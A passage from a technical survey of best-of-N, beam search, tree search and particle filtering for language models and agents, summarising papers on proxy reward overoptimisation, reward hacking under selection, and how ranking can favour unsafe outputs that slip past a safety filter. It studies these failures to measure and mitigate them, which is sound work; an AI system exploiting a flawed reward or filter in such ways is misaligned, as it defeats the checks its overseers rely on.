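HedgeTune finds the value of N, λ or μ at which the true reward peaks. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u and uses a sample of outputs with known true rewards to estimate r(u), the average true reward at that percentile. For best-of-N, it then solves

∫ r(u)·(1 + N ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + N ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. With N = 8, this boundary is at the 88th percentile, so a slightly larger N takes probability from outputs below the 88th percentile and gives it to those above. At the solution, the true reward gained above the boundary equals the true reward lost below it. For the invented agent the solution is 8.07, which HedgeTune would round to eight. If the true reward has more than one turning point, the method may stop at a trough or at the lower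 of two peaks.

In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments with single answers, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ kept the true reward at its peak at values of N where it had already declined under plain best-of-N. For the proxies whose best N was 1, the best λ was zero. Khalaf and colleagues tune λ once, and they suggest getting the true rewards for this from a stronger judge or a more expensive reward model. Errors in those rewards carry over to the tuned λ.

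### Choosing N from logged data

HedgeTune requires a true reward for every output in its sample. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only one labeled answer per prompt. It draws more answers without labels and scores them to find where the labeled answer ranks. If the labeled answer outscores a share F of the others, best-of-N is N·F^(N−1) times as likely to return it as a single draw is. For N = 8, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.8 and a median answer gets 0.06. The weighted average of the true rewards estimates the value of best-of-8, and the same extra answers can be reused for other values of N.

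The BoN-DR estimator adds a model that predicts true rewards. It averages the predictions for the answers that best-of-N would choose, then uses the weighted labels to correct errors in the predictions. A poor prediction model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

Schweisthal and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single answer, allowing for the number of values of N compared. They choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. They use the bound because choosing the N with the highest estimated value would bring back the winner's curse among values of N. With enough data, the chance that their choice is worse than a single answer is at most 5%.

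In a test on GSM8K with 3,973 labeled answers, the best N was 1 when the reward model OASST selected among answers from Qwen3.5-4B, and best-of-256 lost 1.5 percentage points. Choosing the N with the highest estimate led to a harmful N in 73% of repetitions, and the lower-bound rule reduced this to 14%. That is still well above 5%, because large values of N put nearly all the weight on a few answers. At N = 256, the 3,973 labels were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones. The rule also gives up some of the gain when the selector is good. When Skywork, a better reward model, selected among answers from Gemma-2-2B, the rule gained 20.6 points, compared with 23.7 for best-of-256.

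The loss of data matters for agents because their benchmarks are small. The effective number of labels is roughly n(2N − 1)/N², so 500 tasks with one labeled run each would give about 117 effective labels at N = 8 and 61 at N = 16, making an improvement of a few points hard to detect. Each extra unlabeled answer would also require a complete run. If hidden tests can easily label every run, a developer would do better to label them all. The method suits cases in which labeling a run takes more work than producing it, such as when a project's maintainers must review it.

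### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic sampling limits how strongly selection can favour any high-scored answer, including a good one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative, and lower the scores of unfamiliar answers instead. Their method, caution, works as follows:

1. Generate ordinary answers to a set of training prompts. The answers need no labels.
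2. Train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on those answers.
3. For each new candidate, measure the predictor's squared error. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the training answers.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, and pick the candidate with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K prompts and tested it on other GSM8K questions, on MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B and the reward model was OASST. The table lists the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512.

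| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak by about three points. But familiarity alone did nearly as well there and better on the other two sets, so the reward model contributed little or did harm. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required final line with the result, so some of the gain may come from the predictor having learned to flag badly formatted answers, which a simple format check could also catch.

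The predictor has to be accurate, but only up to a point. Larger predictors reproduced the activations more accurately but selected worse answers, because they were also accurate on unfamiliar answers. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's activations, the best accuracy at N = 512 dropped from 81.0% to 74.9%.

### Filtering before maximizing

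Developers often add a safety filter before selection. In constrained best-of-N, a system draws N candidates, discards those whose safety score is below a threshold, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can favour the unsafe outputs that the filter missed. If 1% of all outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output, the system returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. This can happen even when the filter's average error is very small, because the result depends on how the safe and unsafe outputs that pass compare at the highest rewards.

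In their main experiment, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier to decide which were truly unsafe. With Beaver as the reward model, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With Skywork, it fell to 6.8% using the same candidates and filter, so the increase with Beaver came from its ranking. Cases in which only unsafe responses passed the filter accounted for just 1.6 percentage points of both the Beaver and Skywork figures at N = 256.

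Wachi and colleagues' remedy is to apply pessimistic weights to the outputs that pass the filter. If a share k of those outputs is unsafe, any rule with coverage coefficient C relative to them returns an unsafe one with probability at most

k + √((C − 1)·k·(1 − k))

for every N. They call this coverage control. It cannot remove the unsafe outputs that the filter let through, and the limit is loose: with k = 1% and C = 2, it is 11%. Nor is the pessimistic rule always safer than plain selection. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection.

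The same analysis applies to coding systems like All Hands AI's, which discard patches that fail tests and rank the rest with a critic. A wrong patch that passes the tests corresponds to the unsafe response. The theory covers whole trajectories if the N runs are independent, but Wachi and colleagues exclude beam search, tree search and other stepwise methods.

### From single answers to long runs

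The experiments on pessimism, HedgeTune, Best-of-Poisson, caution, BoN-DR and constrained best-of-N all used single answers. The closest multi-turn test uses simulated robots. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, let a robot policy propose up to 75 short action sequences at each of up to 40 decisions per episode. The selector simulated each proposal and scored its progress and safety. The researchers could add errors to this simulation without changing the robot's actual environment.

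Across 60 tasks, the policy alone completed 43.8% of episodes safely. Best-of-75 selection raised this to 49.8% with an accurate simulation and to 47.0% on average with a flawed one. On some tasks, though, selection with the flawed simulation did worse with 75 candidates than with five or 30.

Soft best-of-N recovered some of the loss. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, soft best-of-N raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the arm responded too strongly, the rate rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noise in the predicted object positions, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. These gains are probably slightly inflated, because each comes from the best of several settings tried on the same tasks, and no single setting was best in all three cases.

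Khattar and colleagues also refitted the weights on progress and safety to match the accurate simulation. This slightly improved results for the over-responsive arm but lowered safe completion for the under-responsive arm from 54.2% to 48.8%. Filtering for safety first would not have solved the problem either. With noisy positions, a filter applied to recorded decisions missed an unsafe choice 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. These counts slightly exaggerate the rise, because the five-candidate count omits 268 decisions where the filter rejected every candidate.

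It is not yet clear how much harm from reward hacking there is to prevent in language-model agents. Bhandari and colleagues found that reward hacking was rare when plain best-of-N was applied at every turn, and not significantly more common than without it.

Best-of-N over complete runs satisfies the requirement of independent candidates if the runs share no state. When selection happens at every turn, the candidates are independent given the history, but earlier selections shaped that history. The departure from the generator, measured by the coverage coefficient, also compounds. If no two candidates have equal scores, best-of-N has a coefficient of N²/(2N − 1) at each turn, and these coefficients multiply over a run. With N = 2, the coefficient is 4/3 per turn and about 560 million over 70 turns. To keep it at 5 for the whole run, a rule could allow only about 1.023 per turn, which is close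 to choosing at random. The guarantees for a single answer therefore provide almost no assurance for a long run with selection at every turn, although these worst-case calculations do not predict that such selection will fail.

HedgeTune and BoN-DR also need true labels. Hidden tests can provide them for complete runs on a benchmark, but the best N there may not suit a developer's own tasks, particularly if those are longer. Labels for single actions are much harder to get. A system would have to continue from each candidate action several times and count the successes, which requires an environment that can return to the same state each time. Khattar and colleagues could restore their simulator this way and score all 75 candidates from the same state, but an agent that has sent an email or changed someone else's database cannot go back to the earlier state.

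Applying caution to a whole trajectory requires a measure of how unfamiliar that trajectory is. Adding up the predictor's errors over all turns would penalize long runs simply for being long, while averaging them could hide one strange but decisive command among 70 ordinary ones. Taking the largest error would catch that command, but might also penalize a run for an unusual error message that the agent handled well. On hard tasks where only 5% of runs succeed, a predictor trained on typical runs would learn mostly from failures and may penalize the rare success. This need not happen, since familiarity did help on MATH-500, where accuracy never exceeded 14%. A developer could test for it by checking whether successful runs have larger prediction errors than failed runs of similar length on the same task.

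## Does beam search still work when the sequence is long?

Selecting among unfinished runs can greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose an agent must get 70 steps right, and each action it samples is correct 80% of the time. A complete run then succeeds about once in six million attempts, which makes best-of-N over complete runs impractical. A search that samples four actions at each step, and always picks a correct one if there is one, succeeds 89% of the time with only 280 sampled actions. But if the selector rejects every correct action at 1% of steps, the success rate falls to 44%. Beam search therefore depends on how accurately the selector evaluates unfinished runs and how many times it has to do so.

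### Exact values

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes an ideal score for a prefix (the part of a sequence produced so far), which is the reward of the prefix's best possible completion. With this score, beam search finds the best outcome at any width, even 1, as long as it considers every possible next action, because at each step it keeps a prefix that can still lead to the best outcome.

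This score is usually impossible to compute. Learned critics instead estimate the average reward when the generator continues from the prefix, which is easier to measure. Even a perfectly accurate average can mislead beam search. In the paper's example, a sequence consists of H binary digits, and the generator picks each digit with a coin flip. The reward is

- 1 if the first digit is 0 and the whole second half is 0,
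- 2^(1−H/2) if the first digit is 1, whatever follows,
- 0 otherwise.

Sequences that start with 0 have an average reward of 2^(−H/2), and those that start with 1 have twice that. No other digit in the first half changes these averages, so every prefix that starts with 1 outranks every prefix that starts with 0. By the midpoint there are 2^(H/2−1) prefixes that start with 1, enough to fill any beam up to that width. With 40 digits, a beam of up to 524,288 prefixes therefore ends with a reward of about 0.000002 instead of 1. Sampling sequences in proportion to their probability times their reward would give an average reward of at least 1/3.

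A second example scores prefixes by the average of exp(reward/β), which gives more weight to high rewards. As β approaches zero, this score ranks prefixes by their best completions, and beam search succeeds. But even when β shrinks in proportion to 1/H, beam search can still need a width above 2^(H/2−1). With a narrower beam, it gets a reward of 1/2 in this example, while sampling from the corresponding target distribution gets about 2/3.

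Both examples depend on partial credit. On a pass-or-fail task, the average reward is the probability of success, and at least one next action always has a success probability no lower than that of the current state. If the values are exact, every action is available and the environment responds predictably, then always taking the highest-valued action leads to success whenever success is possible. On most agent benchmarks, the danger therefore comes from errors in the values, not from averaging.

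### How errors compound

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies critic errors with a simple sampler that picks each next action with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the critic's score. If the scores are exact, the sampler produces every correct sequence as often as it should. Suppose sequences consist of the letters a, b and c, a sequence is correct if it contains no c, and the critic overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%. The sampler then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, the average surplus of a's is about half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters, it is almost five standard deviations, and the sampler's output distribution hardly overlaps with the correct one.

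The discrepancy grows in proportion to the error times √H until the two distributions barely overlap. All the outputs are still correct because the critic never accepts a c, so the example shows a growing bias in which correct sequences appear, not a growing failure rate.

In another example, the reward is the share of 1s in a binary sequence, and the critic is one step late. It gives each prefix the score that the previous prefix should have received. All the candidates for the next action then get the same score, so selection has no effect. The sampler should produce about 73% ones but produces 50%, the same as the unaided generator. A critic for a coding agent may have a similar problem if it can recognize a bad command only from the output.

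### Sampling with backtracking

A late score is useless for choosing the next action, but it does reveal whether the previous one was a mistake. The paper's own method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), uses this information by allowing the sampler to go back:

1. Weight the option of undoing the last action by the critic's score for the current prefix.
2. Weight each possible next action by its probability under the generator times the critic's score for the prefix it leads to.
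3. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat until the sequence is complete.

(The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time and runs for a fixed number of steps.)

If the critic is exact, the score of the current prefix equals the average score of the prefixes that follow it, so the sampler goes back half the time. If the critic scores the current prefix at twice that average, the sampler goes back two thirds of the time. An inflated score makes the sampler more likely to enter a prefix but also more likely to leave it, and over a long walk these effects cancel.

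VGB's main guarantee assumes that the critic's score is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that the true reward of a complete sequence is available. For a sequence of H steps, after about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithms, the complete sequences VGB returns follow almost exactly the target distribution. The critic's errors increase the computation but do not accumulate in the output. A walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, so the system may have to restart it about H times, for a total of about H³ moves. A modified version needs about H² moves in total. For 70 steps, H² is 4,900 moves before constants, compared with 70 for a single pass.

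A weaker guarantee holds without the true reward and requires only that the critic's relative errors are small on average over the target distribution. VGB then needs about H⁵ moves, and the guarantee is only that it does not produce typical target sequences far less often than it should. Low mean squared error was enough in Huang and colleagues' analysis of single answers, but it is not enough for long sequences. For any algorithm that relies on the critic without the true reward, the paper constructs a problem in which the critic's mean squared error is low but the algorithm produces at least a quarter of the target distribution exponentially too rarely.

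The experiments are small. In one, a language model completed strings of brackets 32 symbols long, and no tested setting of blockwise best-of-N or blockwise rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB's advantage over the one-way sampler grew with length, even with a trained critic. Most of these gains required extra computation. An agent using VGB would also need an environment that can return to an earlier state, because about half of VGB's moves go backwards.

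### A guarantee for beam search

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove a more favourable result, in which the number of samples grows only polynomially with the length L. Their beam search ranks unfinished sequences by how likely the generator is to produce them, and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished ones. It estimates these likelihoods by sampling, and discards tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) whose estimated probability is below a threshold. Without this filter, rare tokens that happen to come up can crowd out the correct one. The proof makes three assumptions:

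1. The reward model's mean squared error over the generator's outputs is at most ε².
2. There is exactly one best output. Its reward is 1, and the reward model's error on it is at most ε*.
3. At every length t, the log-likelihood of the best output's first t tokens exceeds that of any other t tokens by at least κt, for some κ above zero. He and colleagues call this prefix competitiveness.

With a beam of width b and N samples per prefix, the average reward then falls short of the best by at most

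L·exp(−N/(2CL²)) + (2C/b)·exp(−κ²N/(48C)) + ε* + 2ε√D

where 1/C is the lowest probability the generator gives to any token of the best output, and 1/D is the probability it gives to the whole output. The first term bounds the chance that the filter removes a correct token. The second bounds the chance that the beam drops the best output, and the rest covers errors by the reward model. For a fixed κ and a fixed chance of losing the best output, N has to grow roughly as L², and the total number of samples as L³. The theorem also requires N to exceed a minimum and sets the filter's thresholds from the probabilities of the correct tokens, which a developer would not know.

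This result differs from the coin-flip examples because it assumes prefix competitiveness. In those examples, every prefix of a given length is equally likely, so κ would have to be zero. The assumption is also stronger than it looks. If a prefix differs from the best output's first t tokens only in the last token, the whole gap of κt must come from that token, so the correct token must be at least e^(κt) times as likely as any alternative. With κ = 0.1, the correct token must be about 1,100 times as likely at the 70th position.

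If the assumption holds, always taking the generator's most likely token finds the best output without a beam or a reward model. So the theorem covers cases where the generator's first choice is right at every step and sampling noise is the only obstacle to finding it. He and colleagues also construct a problem where the assumption fails and a beam of width 1 loses the best output at least three quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws.

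When the reward model is imperfect, the last term of the theorem's bound still grows exponentially with sequence length. If the generator gives each correct token a probability of 80%, D is about six million at 70 tokens, and the last term is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.0002. He and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In their simulation with 80% success per step, best-of-N and majority voting deteriorated quickly as sequences got longer, while beam search held up. That simulation favours beam search, because at 80% the correct token is always the generator's first choice.

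### Wider beams on mathematics problems

Experiments with real selectors test beam search when neither exact values nor prefix competitiveness is guaranteed. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH. Beam search kept b partial solutions and extended each in eight ways, while independent sampling produced b solutions. The generators were fine-tuned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. The selector was either a value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will reach the right answer, or a process reward model. They measured coverage, which is pass@N applied to the b solutions from either method.

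Guided beam search was clearly better than independent sampling when each method produced only one solution. With the process reward model on GSM8K, it led by over 20%. But independent sampling had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and was about 5% ahead at 32. With the value model on MATH, independent sampling caught up at four solutions and was about 20% ahead at 32. Beam search fell behind even though it generated roughly eight times as much text.

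The reversal was larger on harder problems. With the value model, search led by 11.6% on the easiest level of MATH with one solution but trailed by 3.1% with 32. On the hardest level, it went from 7.0% ahead to 23.9% behind. When the models had trained only on the easier levels, search trailed by 32.8% on the hardest one. Pruning should save the most sampling on the hardest problems, but they also have the fewest valid partial solutions for the selector to find.

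Yu, Li and Wang examined why searches failed when the value model kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and benchmark, valid partial solutions existed at some step but the value model discarded them all. In the rest, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step. The validity labels are imperfect because every completion may miss a valid path, or one may reach the right answer by luck, but selection still appears to cause the large majority of failures.

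Yu, Li and Wang made selection less greedy by drawing eight candidates at random, with a preference for high scores, instead of always keeping the eight highest-scored. This increased how often at least one valid path was kept by 2.8% to 6.1% on MATH, and by up to 11.8% on a difficulty level missing from the training data. Of the three settings they tried, the one that gave the scores the least weight worked best on MATH.

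Coverage does not measure how often a system would submit a right answer. Independent sampling may produce more correct solutions but make the final choice harder. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of the selected answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 over complete solutions averaged 72.7%, and the better of two beam searches with a width of four averaged 71.9%. Monte Carlo tree search, which completes partial solutions and uses the final scores to decide where to branch next, averaged 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the searches generated considerably more text. Pass@8 was 79.8%, so the generator sometimes found a right answer that the selector did not pick.

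The selector's scores were also less correlated with the correctness of the final answer early in a solution, at about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search relies on these weaker early scores, while the best version of best-of-8 uses only the final score. Best-first search did far worse, at 46.0%. It always extends the highest-scored unfinished solution anywhere in the tree, and reached fewer complete solutions than the other methods.

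Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, attribute the harm from wide beams to the winner's curse. They suppose that one of n candidates is right, that its score averages Δ more than the others' scores, and that all scores have normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest-scored wrong candidate then gets a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from luck. This bonus exceeds Δ once n is greater than

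1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

which is about 2.6 for Δ = σ, 8.4 for Δ = 2σ and 91 for Δ = 3σ. Dalal and colleagues conclude that search is expected to degrade performance beyond this number. That does not follow for a real generator, because their model adds only wrong candidates as the pool grows. If right candidates keep appearing at a constant rate, equal normal noise produces a concave ROC curve, and by Dorner and colleagues' theorem a larger pool never makes a single choice worse. Wide beams therefore need some other kind of error to do harm, such as wrong steps that the selector consistently overrates.

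In the same paper's experiment, the effect of beam search depended heavily on the selector. Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they ranked candidates by the model's own confidence in the text, a width of 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and made almost no difference for Qwen. When they used a process reward model instead, the same width raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

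*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two scores that beam search could use. One rates whether the latest step is correct, and the other rates whether the partial solution is likely to reach the right answer. For example, a step that restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. The experiments used a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and the beam searches kept five partial solutions and sampled five continuations of each. The table lists accuracy on MATH, accuracy on a set of science questions, and average accuracy over five benchmarks.

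| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 587 |
| 25 solutions, vote weighted by score | 80.5% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search by step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search by predicted success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| The same, with a majority vote over the beam | 79.0% | 66.6% | 60.7% | 12,639 |

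Beam search guided by step correctness did worse on average than a single solution, although it generated over 30 times as much text. It helped on MATH, the source of the selector's training data. Beam search guided by predicted success nearly matched weighted voting, and did slightly better once a majority vote replaced the final selection.

These results qualify those of Yu, Li and Wang, whose value model also predicted success but fell behind at four solutions. Their comparison counted a problem as solved if any solution in the pool was correct, while Fadeeva and colleagues scored only the submitted answer and used a selector that was larger and newer than the generator. With a strong enough selector, a narrow beam can be worth the extra compute. Wider beams sometimes lowered accuracy. On subsets of 100 problems, beam search stayed competitive on MATH as the width and the number of continuations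 rose together from 1 to 8. Accuracy began to fall at a width of about five on OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics set, and at about three on ScienceQA when beam search selected by step correctness.

Fadeeva and colleagues propose a method that, instead of ranking candidates, samples one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability that rises with both scores. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it draws one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions separately and takes a majority vote. This averaged 63.1% with 15,179 tokens per problem, which supports using an imperfect score to weight choices rather than to rank them strictly.

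None of these experiments tested sequences as long as an agent's run. Solutions in the last experiment averaged between three and ten steps, depending on the benchmark, while the unaided agents on Terminal-Bench averaged 65 to 70 turns.

### Beam and tree search with agents

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) compares the main procedures on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches and work with files. The agent used GPT-4.1, with four samples at a time and a beam width of two. The selector was a model prompted to compare all the candidates together and pick the best.

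| Procedure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single run | 55.8% |
| Best-of-N over complete runs | 63.0% |
| Best-of-N at every turn | 58.8% |
| Beam search | 57.0% |
| Diverse tree search (several separate beam searches) | 55.8% |

Beam search solved only two more tasks than a single run, and best-of-N over complete runs solved twelve more. Each solve rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the order of the procedures in the middle of the table is uncertain. When the selector instead scored candidates one at a time, beam search solved 53.9% of tasks and tree search 50.9%, both below a single run.

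The order was different on the hardest of GAIA's three levels, where best-of-N at every turn solved 38.5% of tasks, beam search 34.6%, best-of-N over complete runs 30.8% and a single run 26.9%. The level has only 26 tasks and each method beat the next by a single task, so the results are only weak evidence that early selection helps most when complete successes are rare.

Li and Tao found that beam search did worse than a single run on all three benchmarks where they could use it. The agents answered questions by running read-only queries on a table database or a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). A prompted model scored each step, and no procedure could check its answers during the search.

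| Procedure | WikiSQL | WikiTQ | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 39.2% | 28.6% | 13.0% |
| Beam search | 27.5% | 26.5% | 7.2% |
| Beam search in which each candidate sees the earlier ones | 39.2% | 30.6% | 27.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 49.0% | 38.8% | 23.2% |
| Pass@5 (no selection) | 49.0% | 40.8% | 31.9% |

The last row is only a ceiling for best-of-5, so it does not show that best-of-N would beat tree search. The sets are also small, with 49 to 69 questions each. The knowledge-graph set consists of 60 questions that a single run had failed and nine that it had solved, which fixes the single-run rate at 13.0%. Beam search solved only five of these 69 questions, even though the selection favours any other procedure, which can gain on 60 questions and lose on only nine.

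Li and Tao attribute the problem to candidates being too similar. Candidates for a step often proposed the same action, or the same apology for not finding an answer, so the selector had nothing to choose between. When they showed each new candidate the earlier candidates' actions and the results, the success rate on the knowledge graph rose from 7.2% to 27.5%, the only statistically significant gain among the three. The similarity explains why selection did not help, but not why beam search did worse than a single run. This may be partly because the single run used the model's most likely output at every step, while beam search sampled more randomly. The selector may also have preferred bad steps.

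Monte Carlo tree search did better than beam search on all three benchmarks. It can return to an earlier point after a branch turns out badly, whereas beam search cannot recover a path it has dropped. Backtracking also gave the agent more chances to try different actions. When tree search was in use, conditioning new candidates on earlier attempts brought no gain on the two table benchmarks.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applied best-first search to web agents on 910 tasks in VisualWebArena and 812 in WebArena, two benchmarks built on working copies of websites. A prompted model estimated the value of each state 20 times from the instructions and the agent's actions and screenshots so far, and the system averaged the estimates. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove errors the model makes every time.

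*WebOperator*, the tree search that abandons its earlier states after an irreversible action, solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps. Two earlier tree-search agents using the same model solved 35.8% and 37.2%. With a budget of ten steps, WebOperator solved 42.7%, so the additional search was useful at this scale. The three agents differ in more than their search methods, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of tree search compared with making several complete attempts.

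In software engineering, *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses parts of earlier runs without using a model to score them. Each new attempt either starts afresh or branches from an intermediate step of an archived run. The system chooses that step based on its potential for exploring the code repository and the amount of reasoning it involved. On SWE-benchVerified, this reduced cost by up to 17.4% and raised the share of solved problems by up to 3.8% compared with repeating complete runs. The agents also explored parts of the repository that repeated runs had seldom visited. Branching can therefore save work in long runs without a selector that ranks every unfinished run, provided the system can restore the chosen step.

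## Does selection concentrate on a few candidates?

Selection discards most of what the generator produces, and the candidates it keeps may be similar. Keeping several gives little protection if they all contain the same mistake. Selection can concentrate by moving the agent far from the generator's usual behaviour, by keeping runs that share most of their history, or by giving a few candidates nearly all the weight. The calculations below illustrate each effect with invented settings, and are not published results unless a paper is named.

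### Distance from the generator

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula Gao and colleagues used, ln N − (N − 1)/N, is only an upper bound. Choosing one of eight complete runs therefore shifts the agent's behaviour by a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats.

When selection happens at every turn, this limit applies to each one, and the limits add up. Selection multiplies the probability of a run by some factor at each turn, so the logarithm of the overall factor is the sum of the logarithms of these factors. The environment's responses cancel out because it responds to a given action in the same way with or without selection. Beirami and colleagues prove the result for text generated in blocks, where the limit is the limit for one block times the average number of blocks. For an agent that averages 40 turns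 and chooses among eight actions at each, the limit is 48 nats. A single choice among complete runs would need about 2 × 10²¹ runs to have the same limit.

The average number of turns must come from runs made with selection, which can be much shorter than runs without it. The larger of the two generators that Bhandari and colleagues tested averaged 69.5 turns without selection but 33.9 when a selector chose among eight actions per turn. Using the shorter average lowers the limit from 84 nats to 41.

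Success alone requires a much smaller shift. If half of a generator's runs on a task succeed, a policy that produces only the successful ones, in their usual proportions, is 0.7 nats from the generator. If 5% succeed, the distance is 3 nats. An agent that moved close to 41 nats would have changed mostly in ways that success does not require. Some of these changes may be harmless habits, such as the preference Bhandari and colleagues found in their selectors for actions with longer shell commands, which often chained several operations together.

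The actual shift is smaller than the formula's limit when candidates repeat. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the selector prefers 1. Best-of-8 almost always returns 1, but this only doubles that output's probability. The shift is 0.67 nats and cannot exceed 0.69 however large N is, while the formula's limit keeps growing with N.

Agents often face turns where one command is the obvious next step. Beirami and colleagues give a tighter limit that depends on how likely the generator is to propose the selector's top-ranked output. For N = 8, the limit is 1.13 nats if that probability is 20%, 0.67 if it is 50%, and 0.11 if it is 90%. If the probability is 90% at 30 of an agent's 40 turns, the limit for the whole run falls from 48 nats to about 15.

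Complete runs are almost never identical, so duplicates hardly affect selection among them. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the shift by at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two draws are identical. For N = 8, the overstatement is below 0.1 nats if that probability is less than about one in 1,100.

Ties also make the shift smaller than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that every output has a different score. If a judge only passes or fails runs, half of them pass, and the system picks at random among the best, the shift is 0.67 nats, the same as in the example with 0 and 1. Coarse scores make selection weaker, which limits both how much it can help and how much it can harm.

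### Shared ancestors in a beam

KL divergence does not measure whether the runs in a beam resemble each other. Suppose a beam search keeps W runs and extends each in M ways, and the scores carry no information, so the search in effect keeps W of the WM candidates at random. Two survivors then come from the same parent with probability

(M − 1) / (WM − 1)

With W = M = 4, this probability is 0.2 at each step. The chance that two survivors have a common ancestor within the last 20 steps is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. On average, all four survivors descend from a single run about seven steps earlier. At turn 70, the four runs would typically be identical up to about turn 63, so they would all contain any mistake made before that point.

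Widening the beam reduces this concentration only slowly. With M = 4, the beam would have to hold about 76 runs for two survivors to have a 50% chance of separate histories over 70 steps.

When scores are uninformative, each survivor succeeds as often as an ordinary run, but the survivors tend to succeed or fail together. If an ordinary run succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of four independent runs succeeds 76% of the time, compared with 30% for four runs that share every decisive step.

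Informative scores usually make the surviving runs share ancestors sooner, because the children of a high-scoring run tend to score highly too. This helps if the shared history is sound, since the search then concentrates on good runs, but it hurts if the selector overrated an early step, because the alternatives have already been dropped. A system can prevent such sharing by running several separate beams, though the search within each beam is then narrower.

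### Weights that accumulate over steps

Particle filtering is a softer alternative to beam search. It keeps a set of unfinished solutions, called particles, and gives each a weight based on its scores. If a system multiplies the step scores together without ever discarding a particle, small differences accumulate until a few particles dominate. The effective sample size measures this:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

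Ten equal weights give an effective sample size of 10, and one overwhelming weight gives a size close to 1.

Suppose the logarithm of each step's score varies independently between particles with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that a score one standard deviation above average multiplies the weight by 1.35. After T steps, the effective share of the particles is roughly exp(−0.09T), so 64 particles count as about 26 after 10 steps and about two after 40. But this formula describes very large pools. A pool of 64 often lacks the extreme weights that bring the average down, so its effective size after 40 steps would more typically be about nine. By either estimate, most of the particles no longer affect the result, even if the scores are pure noise.

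Particle filters handle uneven weights by resampling. At each step, *Rollout Roulette* (2025) draws a new set of particles (partial solutions) of the same size from the current ones, sampling with replacement and using probabilities based on a process reward model's scores. High-scored particles tend to get several copies, and low-scored ones tend to disappear. The paper argues that this balances exploiting promising solutions with exploring uncertain ones, since a low-scored particle still has some chance of surviving.

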